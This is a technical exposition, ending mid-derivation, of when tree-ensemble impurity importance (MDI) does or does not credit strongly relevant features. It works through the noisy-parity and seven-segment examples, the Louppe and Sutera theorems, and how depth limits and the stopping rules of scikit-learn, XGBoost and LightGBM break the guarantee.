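# Whether tree-ensemble importance scores can miss strongly relevant features

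## Relevant features, tree ensembles and split-based importance

Random forests and boosted trees predict a target, such as a diagnosis or a price, from a table of inputs called features. Both combine many decision trees. A decision tree groups the rows of the table using a series of questions, each about one feature, until the rows in each group have similar target values. Software then computes an importance score for every feature, which is roughly how much the questions about that feature helped with the grouping. *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) describes these scores as widely used to choose which features to keep, and *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of feature-selection methods on real tables, includes the scores from forests with default settings.

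In an ordinary tree ensemble, a feature can have an importance score of zero even if it carries information about the target that all the other features together lack. This cannot happen under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and an unlimited number of fully grown trees.

### Information and relevance

The definitions rest on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a target Y whose values y have probabilities p(y),

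H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a constant has none. The conditional entropy H(Y | B) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows the values of a set of features B. Conditional mutual information is the further drop that comes from learning a feature X as well:

I(X; Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, X).

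It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X adds nothing about Y to what B already gives.

The noisy-parity example shows how much depends on B. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they agree. Let X3 be Y with 10% of its values flipped at random. X1 alone gives 0 bits of information about Y, since Y is still a fair coin whatever X1 is, and the same holds for X2. Together, X1 and X2 determine Y. X3 alone gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

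Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, set out the vocabulary that most later work uses, which John and colleagues had proposed in 1994. In terms of information, with V for the full set of features, it runs as follows:

- X is strongly relevant if I(X; Y | V without X) > 0, so that it still carries information when one knows all the others.
- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but I(X; Y | B) > 0 for some smaller set B, which may be empty.
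- X is irrelevant if I(X; Y | B) = 0 for every B.

In the noisy-parity example, X1 is strongly relevant because knowing X2 and X3 still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y, and adding X1 removes all of it. X2 is strongly relevant for the same reason. X3 is only weakly relevant because it helps predict Y on its own but adds nothing once X1 and X2 are known.

Kohavi and John used two grades of relevance because the four single-grade definitions they tried gave odd results. Their test case has five Boolean features, with Y = X1 XOR X2, X4 always the opposite of X2, and X5 always the opposite of X3. Predicting Y requires X1 and either X2 or X4, while X3 and X5 are useless. One of the four definitions made every feature relevant, one made none relevant, and two made only X1 relevant, so none of them separated X2 and X4 from the useless features. With two grades, X1 is strongly relevant, X2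 and X4 are weakly relevant, and X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

Some relevant features are harder to find than others. Sutera, Châtel and colleagues (2017) define the degree of a feature X as the size of the smallest set B of other features for which I(X; Y | B) > 0. The definition appears in *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints*, where they also proved the theorem on strongly relevant features. X3 has degree 0, while X1 and X2 have degree 1 because each is informative only when the other is known. If Y were the parity of ten independent bits, each bit would have degree 9. A method that examines features one at a time finds only those of degree 0. Degree is distinct from strength of relevance. In the noisy-parity example, the strongly relevant features are the ones that carry no information about Y on their own.

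### All relevant features, or a smallest sufficient set

An analyst may want every relevant feature, or only the smallest set that predicts as well as all the features together. The formal version of the smaller target is a Markov boundary, a minimal set of features that, once known, makes the remaining features uninformative about Y. In the noisy-parity example, the relevant features are X1, X2 and X3, and the Markov boundary is X1 and X2.

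Every Markov boundary contains all the strongly relevant features and may contain some weakly relevant ones. In *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) proved that for strictly positive distributions, roughly those where every combination of feature values can occur, the boundary is unique and consists of only the strongly relevant features. For these distributions, a method that finds every strongly relevant feature therefore finds the whole boundary, which is the smallest sufficient set.

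The smallest set is not always the one a scientist wants, as Nilsson and colleagues illustrate with an example from gene expression. Transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, often occur in very small amounts, so instruments measure the activity of their genes poorly. Selecting features for prediction will tend to favour genes with a cleaner signal, even when the transcription factor is the one involved in the cancer being studied.

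Finding all relevant features also takes much more computation than finding only the strongly relevant ones. Checking strong relevance takes one test per feature, given all the others, although this test has little statistical power when there are many features. Checking weak relevance may require trying every possible conditioning set B, and Nilsson and colleagues proved that this exhaustive search is unavoidable in the worst case, even for strictly positive distributions.

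### How trees and ensembles grow

A tree-growing algorithm starts with all rows in one node, the root. It measures how mixed the target values in a node t are by an impurity i(t). For classes this is usually the entropy or the Gini index (the chance that two rows drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes), and for a numerical target it is the variance. A split sends a share p_L of the node's rows to a left child and p_R to a right child, and it lowers the impurity by

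Δi(t) = i(t) − p_L·i(t_L) − p_R·i(t_R).

The algorithm tries the available splits, keeps the one with the largest decrease, and repeats this in each child until a stopping rule applies. Each final node, or leaf, predicts its most common class or its mean.

This procedure is greedy. It chooses the best immediate split without considering what that split would make possible further down the tree. Louppe (2014) explains in *Understanding Random Forests* that trees are built this way because finding the smallest tree that fits the data is an NP-complete problem, far too slow to solve exactly on a large table. Greedy splitting usually does little harm, but it matters for XOR, where neither X1 nor X2 lowers the impurity at the root.

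Single trees are unstable, so changing a few rows of the data can produce a very different tree. Bagging reduces this instability by growing each tree on its own random sample of the rows, drawn with replacement, and averaging the predictions. A random forest also draws K features at random at each node (many programs call this number mtry) and takes the best split among only those features. If K equals the total number of features, the forest considers all of them at every node. Setting K = 1 means the feature for each split is chosen entirely at random, which produces totally randomized trees.

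Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums the trees' outputs. The trees are usually shallow. Unlike the trees in a random forest, which are grown independently, a boosted tree gains little from splitting on a feature whose information the earlier trees have already used.

### The mean decrease of impurity

Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, proposed to score a feature by the work that its splits do. The mean decrease of impurity (MDI) takes every node t that splits on X, weights the decrease there by the share p(t) of all rows that reach the node, sums within each tree, and averages over the N trees. In the notation of Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, in *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, slightly simplified,

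MDI(X) = (1/N) Σ_trees Σ_nodes p(t)·Δi(t), counting only nodes that split on X.

Suppose a sample from the noisy-parity example has 80 rows, 20 for each combination of X1 and X2, and X3 equals Y in 18 of each 20. Y is 1 in half of the rows, so the root has an entropy of 1 bit. Splitting on X1 or X2 leaves each child with equal numbers of both classes, so entropy does not decrease. Splitting on X3 gives two children of 40 rows, each with 36 rows of one class and 4 of the other. Each child has an entropy of 0.469 bits, a decrease of 0.531, so the algorithm chooses X3.

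In these two nodes, splitting on X1 or X2 alone again gives no improvement, because either split produces children of 20 rows with the same 18 to 2 mixture. If the algorithm splits anyway and breaks the tie in favour of X1, it produces four nodes of 20 rows, and X2 separates the classes perfectly in each of them.

| Feature | Nodes that split on it | Share of rows in each | Decrease in each | MDI in this tree |
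|---|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | 1 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| X1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The scores add up to 1 bit, the whole entropy of Y. With the Gini index they would be 0.32, 0 and 0.18. X1 is strongly relevant but scores zero in this tree, because X2 gets all the credit for a reduction in impurity that required both features. If the tie had gone the other way, X2 would have scored zero instead. Over many trees that break such ties at random, X1 and X2 each average about 0.235, so even in this favourable case X1 gets credit only through the ensemble's random tie-breaking. The weakly relevant X3 still scores more than twice as much as either, so a feature's score is a poor guide to whether it is strongly relevant.

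Boosted trees have similar scores. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) describes the two common in LightGBM, a boosting program. Gain is the total reduction in the loss from the splits on a feature, and split count is the number of times the trees use the feature. The two scores can rank features very differently. In the tree above, X3 has the highest MDI but the lowest split count, and X1 has two splits that don't reduce impurity.

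### Relevance in the data and reliance of the model

"Importance" can mean at least two things. A feature X is relevant if it carries information about Y, and a fitted model relies on X if its output depends on X. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate these and several other notions by asking what it would mean, under each, for a feature to have no importance. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws much the same distinction for explanations of single predictions, and argues that the right choice depends on the application.

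Two models of the noisy-parity data can rely on entirely different features, even though each feature's relevance depends only on the data and so is the same for both. A model that repeats X3 is right 90% of the time and relies on neither X1 nor X2, the strongly relevant features. A model that computes X1 XOR X2 is always right and does not rely on X3.

A tree can also rely on irrelevant features. Kohavi and John ran the tree program C4.5 on a benchmark problem called Monk1, which has three irrelevant features. Five of the resulting tree's 15 internal nodes tested irrelevant features, and its error rate was 24.3%. When C4.5 was given only the three relevant features, the error rate fell to 11.1%.

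Even the most accurate classifier can ignore a strongly relevant feature. Kohavi and John wrote that the best possible model must use every such feature, but Nilsson and colleagues found a counterexample. Let X lie between 0 and 1, and let the probability of the positive class be X/2. X is strongly relevant because that probability varies with X, from 0 to 1/2. But the positive class is never more likely than the negative class, so the most accurate classifier always predicts "negative" and ignores X. This can happen because the classifier outputs only a class label. If the model has to output probabilities instead, then for strictly positive distributions the best one depends on exactly the strongly relevant features.

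*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures a fixed model's reliance on a feature by dividing the model's loss after scrambling the feature by its loss before, so a ratio of 1 means no reliance. This measure is related to the permutation importance that many forest programs report. Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) does not cleanly measure either a model's reliance on a feature or the feature's association with the outcome. The splits belong to a fitted tree, but the credit for each one measures association in the training rows that reach it, and the choice of splits depends on the algorithm's settings. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that MDI does not target any single notion of importance.

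### Exact copies

Relevance and reliance differ most when a feature has an exact copy. If we add a feature X4 that always equals X1 to the noisy-parity data, X1 is no longer strongly relevant, and neither is X4, because each adds no information once the other is known. Both are weakly relevant, and there are now two Markov boundaries, {X1, X2} and {X4, X2}. A guarantee about strongly relevant features still covers X2 but not X1 or X4, even though no model can predict Y perfectly without one of those two.

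A model may nonetheless rely heavily on a copy. Raskutti and colleagues give the case of two identical features and a model that outputs ½X1 + ½X2. Given either feature, the other adds no information about the target. But raising X1 from 0 to 2 while holding X2 at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. In a forest that breaks ties at random, both copies usually get a positive MDI score, while a single tree that splits on only one copy gives the other a score of zero.

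Exact redundancy is common in real tables, often because of how analysts prepare them. Kohavi and John give the example of a category such as colour, which is usually encoded as one yes-or-no feature for each possible value. Each of these features can be worked out from the others, so none of them can be strongly relevant, however much the colour matters.

X1 loses its strong relevance only if the copy is exact. If X4 differs from X1 in a random 1% of rows, X1 is strongly relevant again, but it adds only 0.056 bits of information beyond the other features, compared with 0.469 bits when there was no copy. The guarantee then applies to X1 again, but it ensures only a score above zero, and that score could be very small because X1 adds so little information.

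## The proof that fully grown forests credit every strongly relevant feature

Researchers at the University of Liège established the guarantee in two stages. In 2013, Louppe and colleagues worked out exactly what MDI measures when every split is random. In 2018, Sutera and colleagues showed how much of that result still holds when the algorithm picks the best of several candidate splits, as ordinary forests do.

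Both results concern an idealised forest. The features and the target take a finite number of values, and each split is multiway, with one child for each value of the feature, so no path from the root to a leaf has to split on the same feature twice. The algorithm keeps splitting until every path has used all p features, even where a split yields no gain. The data are unlimited, so the share of rows that reach a node equals the probability of reaching it, and the forest has infinitely many trees.

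### Scores when every split is random

Let K = 1, so that each node splits on a feature chosen at random from those not yet used on its path. With entropy as the impurity, the decrease from splitting on X at a node is the information that X carries about Y among the rows there. Louppe and colleagues proved that the score of X is then

MDI(X) = Σ_k 1/(C(p,k)·(p − k)) · Σ_B I(X; Y | B).

Here k runs from 0 to p − 1, the inner sum runs over every set B of k other features, and C(p,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from p.

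Each weight is the probability that a tree contributes a term for a given set B of k features and one combination of their values. A tree does so if the path matching those values splits on exactly the features in B, in any order, and then on X. The first k features on the path are those in B with probability 1/C(p,k), and X comes next, out of the p − k features left, with probability 1/(p − k). The impurity decrease at the node that splits on X, weighted by the node's share of the rows and summed over all combinations of values for B, is I(X; Y | B).

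There are C(p−1,k) possible sets B of size k, and multiplying that number by the weight gives 1/p for every k. The formula therefore averages the information that X adds to sets of each size, then averages the results over the p sizes. The information that X provides about Y on its own has a weight of 1/p, and so does the information that X adds to all the other features together.

In the noisy-parity example, p is 3, and the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. X1 carries no information alone, 1 bit given X2, none given X3, and 0.469 bits given both X2 and X3. Its score is therefore 1/6 + 0.469/3 = 0.323 bits, and X2 has the same score by symmetry. X3 carries 0.531 bits alone, 0.531 bits given either X1 or X2, and none given both, so its score is 0.354 bits.

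These three scores add up to 1 bit, which is all the information about Y. Louppe and colleagues proved that the scores of all the features always sum to I(V; Y), the information that the features jointly carry about the target. In the sum, the entropy of each node below the root is subtracted once, as the child of a split, and added back if the node is itself split. These terms cancel, leaving the root's entropy H(Y) minus the entropy left in the leaves. In a fully grown tree the leaves hold H(Y | V), so the difference is I(V; Y). The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the splits, so it holds for every K and for every single tree. Because the total is fixed, one feature can gain credit only if others lose it.

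A second theorem shows that, at K = 1, a feature has a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The score is a sum of I(X; Y | B) terms, which are never negative, each with a positive weight. The sum is zero only if every term is zero, which is the definition of irrelevance. All relevant features, strong or weak, therefore get a positive score, whatever their degree.

Irrelevant features also leave the other scores unchanged at K = 1. If a tree splits on a column of noise before it splits on X, it splits on X in several smaller nodes instead of one large one. The shares of the smaller nodes add up to the share of the large node, and the decrease in each is the same as in the large node.

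Sutera and colleagues quote the formula without the factor 1/(p − k), apparently by mistake. Scores computed that way would not sum to the total information, but the omission doesn't affect their argument, which relies only on the weights being positive.

### Masking when K exceeds 1

When K is 2 or more, each node splits on the best of several candidate features, so a feature may never be chosen for an informative split if a slightly better candidate is always available. Louppe and colleagues show this with a feature A that determines Y completely and a slightly noisy copy of it, A′. A′ adds no information about Y once A is known, so it is weakly relevant, while A is strongly relevant by a small margin.

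Suppose that Y is a fair coin flip, A equals Y, and A′ differs from A in a random 1% of rows. A carries 1 bit about Y, and A′ carries 0.919 bits. At K = 1, half the trees split first on A and half on A′, and the scores are 0.540 for A and 0.460 for A′. At K = 2, both features are candidates at the root of every tree, and every tree splits on A. The resulting child nodes are pure, so later splits on A′ gain nothing. A scores 1 bit and A′ scores 0, the same as a column of random numbers, so a zero score no longer implies that a feature is irrelevant, since A′ predicts Y correctly 99% of the time.

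Irrelevant features can now also shift credit between informative ones. If we add a column of pure noise to this example and keep K = 2, the root's candidates in a third of the trees are A′ and the noise column, and the root splits on A′. The score of A′ rises from 0 to 0.306, and the score of A falls to 0.694. The noise column itself still scores zero.

Masking was already a known problem with single trees, and the standard tree-growing method originally included a remedy. Louppe recounts that it credited X at every node with the decrease from its surrogate split, the split on X that best imitates the one the tree actually uses. In the noisy-copy example, A′ would get 0.919 bits at the root even though the tree splits on A. Forests use randomness instead of surrogate splits. A masked feature can be chosen when the draw of K candidates leaves out the feature masking it, or when the random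 sample of rows used to grow a tree favours it. With K equal to p and unlimited data, neither of these occurs.

Louppe and colleagues also measured how scores change with K on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A seven-segment display, as on a pocket calculator, shows one of the ten digits with equal probability. The target is the digit, and the features X1 to X7 record whether each segment is lit. Ten rows, one per digit, reproduce the distribution perfectly, so a forest grown on them behaves as if it had unlimited data. They grew 10,000 trees and obtained these scores in bits:

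| Scores from | X1 (top) | X2 (upper left) | X3 (upper right) | X4 (middle) | X5 (lower left) | X6 (lower right) | X7 (bottom) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.412 | 0.581 | 0.531 | 0.542 | 0.656 | 0.225 | 0.372 | 3.321 |
| K = 1 | 0.414 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.543 | 0.658 | 0.221 | 0.368 | 3.321 |
| K = 2 | 0.362 | 0.663 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.731 | 0.140 | 0.385 | 3.321 |
| K = 3 | 0.327 | 0.715 | 0.496 | 0.484 | 0.778 | 0.126 | 0.392 | 3.321 |
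| K = 4 | 0.309 | 0.757 | 0.489 | 0.445 | 0.810 | 0.122 | 0.387 | 3.321 |
| K = 5 | 0.304 | 0.787 | 0.483 | 0.414 | 0.827 | 0.122 | 0.382 | 3.321 |
| K = 6 | 0.305 | 0.801 | 0.475 | 0.409 | 0.831 | 0.121 | 0.375 | 3.321 |
| K = 7 | 0.306 | 0.799 | 0.475 | 0.412 | 0.835 | 0.120 | 0.372 | 3.321 |

At K = 1 the simulated scores match the formula to within 0.004. The total stays at log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, in every row, but the shares become more unequal as K grows. X2 and X5 are the most informative segments on their own, so at K = 7 one of them is at the root of every tree, and both gain credit. X6 loses almost half of its score. At K = 7 the trees separate all the digits after at most four splits on any path, so the scores don't measure how informative a segment is when four or more others are already known.

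The digits also show that a weakly relevant feature can score higher than a strongly relevant one. A segment is strongly relevant if two digits differ in that segment alone. The digits 1 and 7 differ only in X1, 3 and 9 only in X2, 5 and 9 only in X3, 0 and 8 only in X4, and 5 and 6 only in X5. No pair differs only in X6 or only in X7, so these two are weakly relevant. The first five segments are enough to identify every digit, yet X7 scores higher than X1 at every K from 2 upwards.

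X1's importance still cannot drop to zero, because X1 is the only segment that differs between a 1 and a 7. Every tree has to split on X1 at some node where both digits are present, and that split gains information. This argument works because each digit determines the state of every segment. It fails for noisy parity, where a tree can split on X1 and gain no information, so the general result needs a longer proof.

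### The theorem for every K

Sutera and colleagues studied how to grow forests when a computer's memory cannot hold all the features at once. In their algorithm, each tree sees only q of the p features. Some of the q places may go to features that earlier trees found relevant, and the algorithm fills the rest at random. They prove in Theorem 2 that if q is at least r, the number of relevant features, then every strongly relevant feature has a positive score, whatever the value of K and however many places go to features already found relevant. The theorem also covers ordinary random forests, where every tree has access to all the features (q = p).

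A feature can be masked only if other features can substitute for it, as when A′ lost its credit because A carried the same information. By definition, no combination of other features can substitute for a strongly relevant one, so after a tree has split on all the others, at least one node still has uncertainty that only this feature can reduce. The proof must still show that some trees reach such a node before they split on the feature somewhere it gains nothing.

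The proof in the supplement by Sutera and colleagues goes as follows, for a strongly relevant feature X.

1. It is enough to find one possible tree in which a split on X gains something. No split has a negative gain, so other trees cannot cancel the credit. And since discrete features allow only finitely many different trees, each possible tree makes up a fixed share of an infinite forest.

2. Because X is strongly relevant, there is at least one assignment of values to the other relevant features, with positive probability, under which Y still depends on X. Irrelevant features can be left out of the assignment because knowing them never changes how informative another feature is.

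3. Consider only trees that see all the relevant features and, on every path, split on all of them before any irrelevant one. Such trees occur for every K. As long as a relevant feature is unused, the K candidates can include one. If a relevant candidate has a positive gain, an irrelevant one cannot beat it, since irrelevant features gain nothing. If every candidate has zero gain, the algorithm breaks the tie at random, and a relevant feature can win.

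4. In each of these trees, follow the path that matches the assignment until it reaches the split on X. Suppose, for contradiction, that X gains nothing there in any of the trees.

5. X cannot be the last relevant feature on such a path. If it were, the path would already have fixed all the others at the values in the assignment, Y would depend on X at that node, and the split would have a positive gain.

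6. So X comes earlier, with zero gain. It can have won the node only in a tie with other candidates that also gained nothing. A different outcome of the tie, or a different draw of candidates, puts another relevant feature in its place. The forest therefore also contains a tree with the same splits above that node but with X at least one level further down the matching path.

7. By assumption X gains nothing in the new tree either, so step 6 applies again. Each repetition pushes X further down, and after finitely many of them X is the last relevant feature on the path. Step 5 rules this out, so the assumption in step 4 is false and X has a positive gain in some tree.

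X1 in the noisy-parity example illustrates the proof. The hardest case is K = 3, where every unused feature is a candidate at every node. A suitable assignment is X2 = 0 and X3 = 0, because Y then equals X1 and X1 can still take both values. Every tree splits on X3 at the root, after which X1 and X2 tie at zero gain. X1 gets no credit in branches that split on it next, but in branches that split on X2 first, X1 is used at the bottom and gets its credit there.

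In a 2017 preprint, Sutera and colleagues gave a looser proof. They argued that when K is smaller than the number of features a tree sees, the random draws alone can leave X until the end of the branch. This is not always true, because once K or fewer features remain, all of them are candidates and X may have the largest gain. The published proof avoids this problem because X already gets credit if it is chosen with a positive gain, so the proof needs to move X down the branch only when its gain is zero.

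### What the proof needs

The guarantee depends on every one of the following conditions in the form that Sutera and colleagues prove it:

- Every feature and the target are discrete, and the impurity is entropy.
- Splits are multiway. After a split on a feature, the path fixes its value completely, which is how the path comes to match the assignment in step 2. A two-way split on a feature with many values fixes the value only partly.
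- The data are unlimited. In a finite sample even irrelevant features appear to carry a little information, so they can win nodes, and exact ties become rare.
- The forest is infinite. The proof shows that a tree which credits X exists, and gives no indication of how common such trees are.
- Trees grow fully, and the algorithm goes on splitting when no candidate gains anything. Truncated trees may stop before they reach the node where X counts.
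- The algorithm breaks ties at random.
- Each tree has room for all the relevant features. Where it does not, Sutera and colleagues state a weaker guarantee, without proof, for strongly relevant features of low degree.

The result fails without random tie-breaking. Suppose the algorithm always breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered feature. At K = 3, every tree for the noisy-parity data is then the one tabulated earlier, in which X1 comes before X2 and scores zero. At K = 2, with the two candidates drawn from the unused features, X1 again always comes before X2. In both cases X1, a strongly relevant feature, scores exactly zero in an infinite forest with unlimited data.

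When features have only two values, two-way and multiway splits are the same. Louppe notes that the idealised trees then match those of an ordinary random forest, given unlimited data. The noisy-parity and digit examples use only two-valued features. Most real tables also contain continuous measurements or categories with many values, and Louppe and colleagues list two-way splits, continuous features and finite samples as the gaps in their theory.

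*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020), a later paper on ordinary forests for numerical targets, warns that MDI from a random forest is not guaranteed to be suitable for selecting features. It also concludes that fully developed forests, in which each leaf holds a single row, give inaccurate scores and should not be used for this purpose. Full growth secures credit for a strongly relevant feature when data is unlimited, but in a real sample the deepest splits are based on only a handful of rows, and much of the credit from those splits is for noise.

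### A positive score and a low rank

Even when every condition holds, a positive score may be a small one. With two or more candidates drawn from the unused features at each node where that many remain, the exact scores for the noisy-parity example are:

| Feature | Relevance | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | strong | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.234 |
| X2 | strong | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.234 |
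| X3 | weak | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.531 |

The K = 3 scores are those of the tree worked out earlier, averaged over random tie-breaks between X1 and X2. At K = 2, a third of the trees draw only X1 and X2 at the root. In these trees, the root split on one of them gains nothing, splitting on the other then removes the full bit of uncertainty, and X3 scores zero. The average scores at K = 2 happen to equal those at K = 1. For every K, the forest gives both strongly relevant features, X1 and X2, positive scores but ranks them below X3, which adds nothing once they are known.

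The ranking depends on K and on the amount of noise in X3. X3 ranks first only if fewer than about 11% of its values are flipped at K = 1, or fewer than about 17% at K = 3. Between these limits, the choice of K decides the ranking, even though the data and the relevance of each feature stay the same. With 15% flipped, X3 scores 0.260 at K = 1, while X1 and X2 score 0.370 each. At K = 3, X3 scores 0.390, while X1 and X2 score 0.305 each.

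A strongly relevant feature can score much lower than this. Suppose X3 is removed, Y is still X1 XOR X2, and X2 equals 1 in 49% of rows instead of half. X1 still supplies a full bit of information about Y once X2 is known. But the imbalance also gives X1 about 0.0003 bits on its own, while X2 alone has none. This breaks the tie at the root when K = 2, so every tree splits on X1 first, which credits X1 with 0.0003 bits and X2 with the other 0.9997. At K = 1 the two features score 0.500 each. The theorem holds at K = 2, because X1's score is above zero, but almost any practical cut-off would discard X1. X1 loses credit here because it is chosen at the root, which is the reverse of masking. A smaller imbalance lowers its score further until, at exactly one half, the tie returns and random tie-breaking restores the score to 0.500.

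No threshold on the scores can therefore separate strong from weak relevance. Sutera and colleagues suggest using K itself. At K = 1, every relevant feature gets a positive score. Raising K never increases the number of weakly relevant features with positive scores, and all the strongly relevant ones keep theirs. For strictly positive distributions, the set of features with positive scores therefore moves closer to the Markov boundary, but it may never reach it. X3, for example, still has a positive score at K = 3, the highest possible K. That distribution is not strictly positive, since X1 and X2 determine Y, but a small change makes it so. Let X3 be a noisy copy of X1 XOR X2, and let Y be a separate copy of X1 XOR X2 with 1% of values flipped. X3 is still only weakly relevant, yet every tree still splits on it at the root when K = 3.

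Another problem with K above 1 is that two features can add the same information to every set of others and still get different scores, as Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) point out in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. This cannot happen at K = 1, because the scores are then Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by a fixed rule. At higher K, the choice at each node depends on how informative a feature is at the particular values on that path. Two features that are equally informative on average over all values can differ there, so one may be chosen over the other at some nodes.

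## Depth limits, stopping rules and impurity choices that break the guarantee

Even with unlimited data and infinitely many trees, a forest is guaranteed to give every strongly relevant feature a positive score only if its trees grow fully, keep splitting when no split yields a gain, and use an impurity measure that responds to every way a feature can affect the target. Widely used programs violate these conditions, often in their default settings.

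### Shallow trees

The depth of a tree is the largest number of splits on any path from the root to a leaf. Louppe proves that when every split is random, a depth limit of q keeps only the first q terms of the formula for K = 1. These terms measure what a feature adds to sets of at most q − 1 others, so a relevant feature gets a positive score only if its degree is below q. Stumps, which are trees with a single split, find only the features that are informative on their own. Finding one bit of a ten-bit parity requires trees of depth at least ten.

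At higher K, even a low degree is not enough. These are the exact scores for the noisy-parity example, in bits:

| Depth limit | X1 and X2 (each), K = 1 | X3, K = 1 | X1 and X2 (each), K = 3 | X3, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.354 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.354 | 0.234 | 0.531 |

At K = 3, X1 and X2 gain importance only at the third split on a path, after splits on X3 and the other bit. Trees of depth 1 or 2 therefore give both features an importance of exactly zero, even though the features are strongly relevant and their degree is only 1. At K = 2 and depth 2, they score 0.167 each, because X1 and X2 are the only candidates at the root in a third of the trees.

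A feature can receive zero importance even if its degree is 0. Let Y = 2·X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and use variance as the impurity. Splitting on X1 lowers the variance by 1, and splitting on X2 lowers it by 0.25. In a forest of stumps with K = 2, every tree considers both features and splits on X1, so X2 scores zero.

Boosted stumps do find X2 in this case. Once the early stumps have fitted most of the effect of X1, the remaining error depends mainly on X2, and later stumps split on it. Parity is different, because boosted stumps cannot represent it at all. Their output is a sum of functions of one feature each. Let F(a, b) be that output when X1 = a and X2 = b, with X3 held fixed. Any such sum satisfies

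F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0).

For XOR, the left side would have to be 0 and the right side 2. In the noisy-parity example, the errors of a model built on X3 are also unrelated to X1 alone and to X2 alone, so no stump gains anything by splitting on either, and both score zero after any number of rounds.

Boosted trees of depth 2 can represent XOR, but the algorithm may never build the trees needed to do so. Boosting programs usually add only a fraction of each new tree's prediction, so a little of X3's effect is always left to fit. If every feature is a candidate, each new tree splits on X3 at the root. That leaves one more level, where splitting on X1 or X2 doesn't improve the fit.

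### Trees that see only some of the features

Another way to restrict a tree is to grow it fully on a random subset of q features. Louppe proves that at K = 1 this produces the same scores as a depth limit of q. With q = 2 in the noisy-parity example, a third of the trees use X1 and X2, and in those trees each scores 0.5 bits on average. Both score zero when paired with X3, so each averages 0.167 bits over all the trees, as in the table.

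The equivalence no longer holds when K exceeds 1. With a depth limit of 2, X1 and X2 get zero importance at K = 3, where every feature competes at every node. They still get 0.167 each if each tree is built on two random features, both of which are candidates at the root, because a third of the trees then exclude X3.

Sutera and colleagues' algorithm fills up to a share α of each tree's q places with features that earlier trees found relevant. At K = 1, every relevant feature of degree below (1 − α)q gets a positive score, because that many places always remain open for exploration. They also give a version for strongly relevant features at every K, without proof, but it can fail when there are more relevant features than places.

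For a counterexample, take four independent fair bits a, b, c and w. The target has four classes, given by w together with the parity of a, b and c. There are three features, each with four values:

- X contains a and a copy of w with 10% of its values flipped.
- S contains b and an exact copy of w.
- T contains c and an exact copy of w.

X is strongly relevant, because the parity cannot be computed without the bit a. Its degree is 0, because its copy of w gives 0.531 bits about the target. If each tree is given two features, with K = 2 and α = 0, any tree that includes X also includes S or T, which gives a full bit and is therefore chosen for the root split. After that split w is known, and X adds nothing because the third bit of the parity is missing. X therefore scores exactly zero, even in an infinite forest with unlimited data.

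### Stopping when no split yields a gain

Many tree-growing programs stop at a node if no available split lowers the impurity. Under this rule, X1 and X2 score zero in the noisy-parity example at every K. A tree that splits on X3 stops immediately afterwards, and a tree that considers only X1 and X2 at the root never splits. The forest's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the 90% that X3 achieves alone.

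The documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library, gives a more permissive rule. A node splits if the decrease in impurity is at least a threshold, which is 0 by default, so a split with zero gain goes ahead. If the K features drawn offer no valid split, the program examines further features until it finds one. A copy of the documentation in OCaml's *package sklearn* adds that the program chooses at random among equally good splits. By default, scikit-learn's random forests have no depth limit. On two-valued features they therefore meet the theorem's conditions on growth and ties, but any threshold above zero would block the first XOR split. The library's user guide lists XOR and parity among concepts that are hard for decision trees to learn.

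XGBoost, a boosting program, never makes a zero-gain split, even when the adjustable minimum loss reduction for a split is 0. The XGBoost documentation gives 0 as the default for that minimum and 6 as the default maximum depth. The source code also contains a fixed threshold of 0.000001, which a forum thread called *Meaning of kRtEps* discusses, and XGBoost makes a split only if the gain is larger than this threshold.

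LightGBM also requires a split to have positive gain, and it logs a message when no further split does. By default, it allows up to 31 leaves per tree and sets no limit on depth. LightGBM's *Parameters Tuning* explains that the program adds nodes according to their gain, regardless of depth. Even if it accepted zero-gain splits, it would make them only when no positive-gain split was available and the tree had fewer than 31 leaves.

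With unlimited data, both boosting programs would give X1 and X2 a gain of zero in every round. Three levels are enough for this example, so their depth limits are not the cause. In a real sample, the two classes are rarely perfectly balanced, so X1 or X2 usually has a small gain by chance.

The stopping rule does no harm at a node where features that are uninformative individually are also uninformative together, because no split further down could reduce the impurity. The general form of this property is called composition. Parity lacks it, but Sutera and colleagues note that a large class of distributions has it, including all jointly Gaussian ones.

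### Features that change only the spread of the target

Entropy and the Gini index fall whenever a split produces children with different mixes of classes. Some other impurities do not always fall, such as the error rate from always predicting a node's most common class. In the example by Nilsson and colleagues, the positive class is never the more likely one, so every split on X leaves a negative majority on both sides. The error rate stays the same, and X scores zero even though it is strongly relevant.

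Variance has a similar gap. The decrease from a split equals the variance of the children's means around the parent's mean:

Δi(t) = p_L·(m_L − m)² + p_R·(m_R − m)²,

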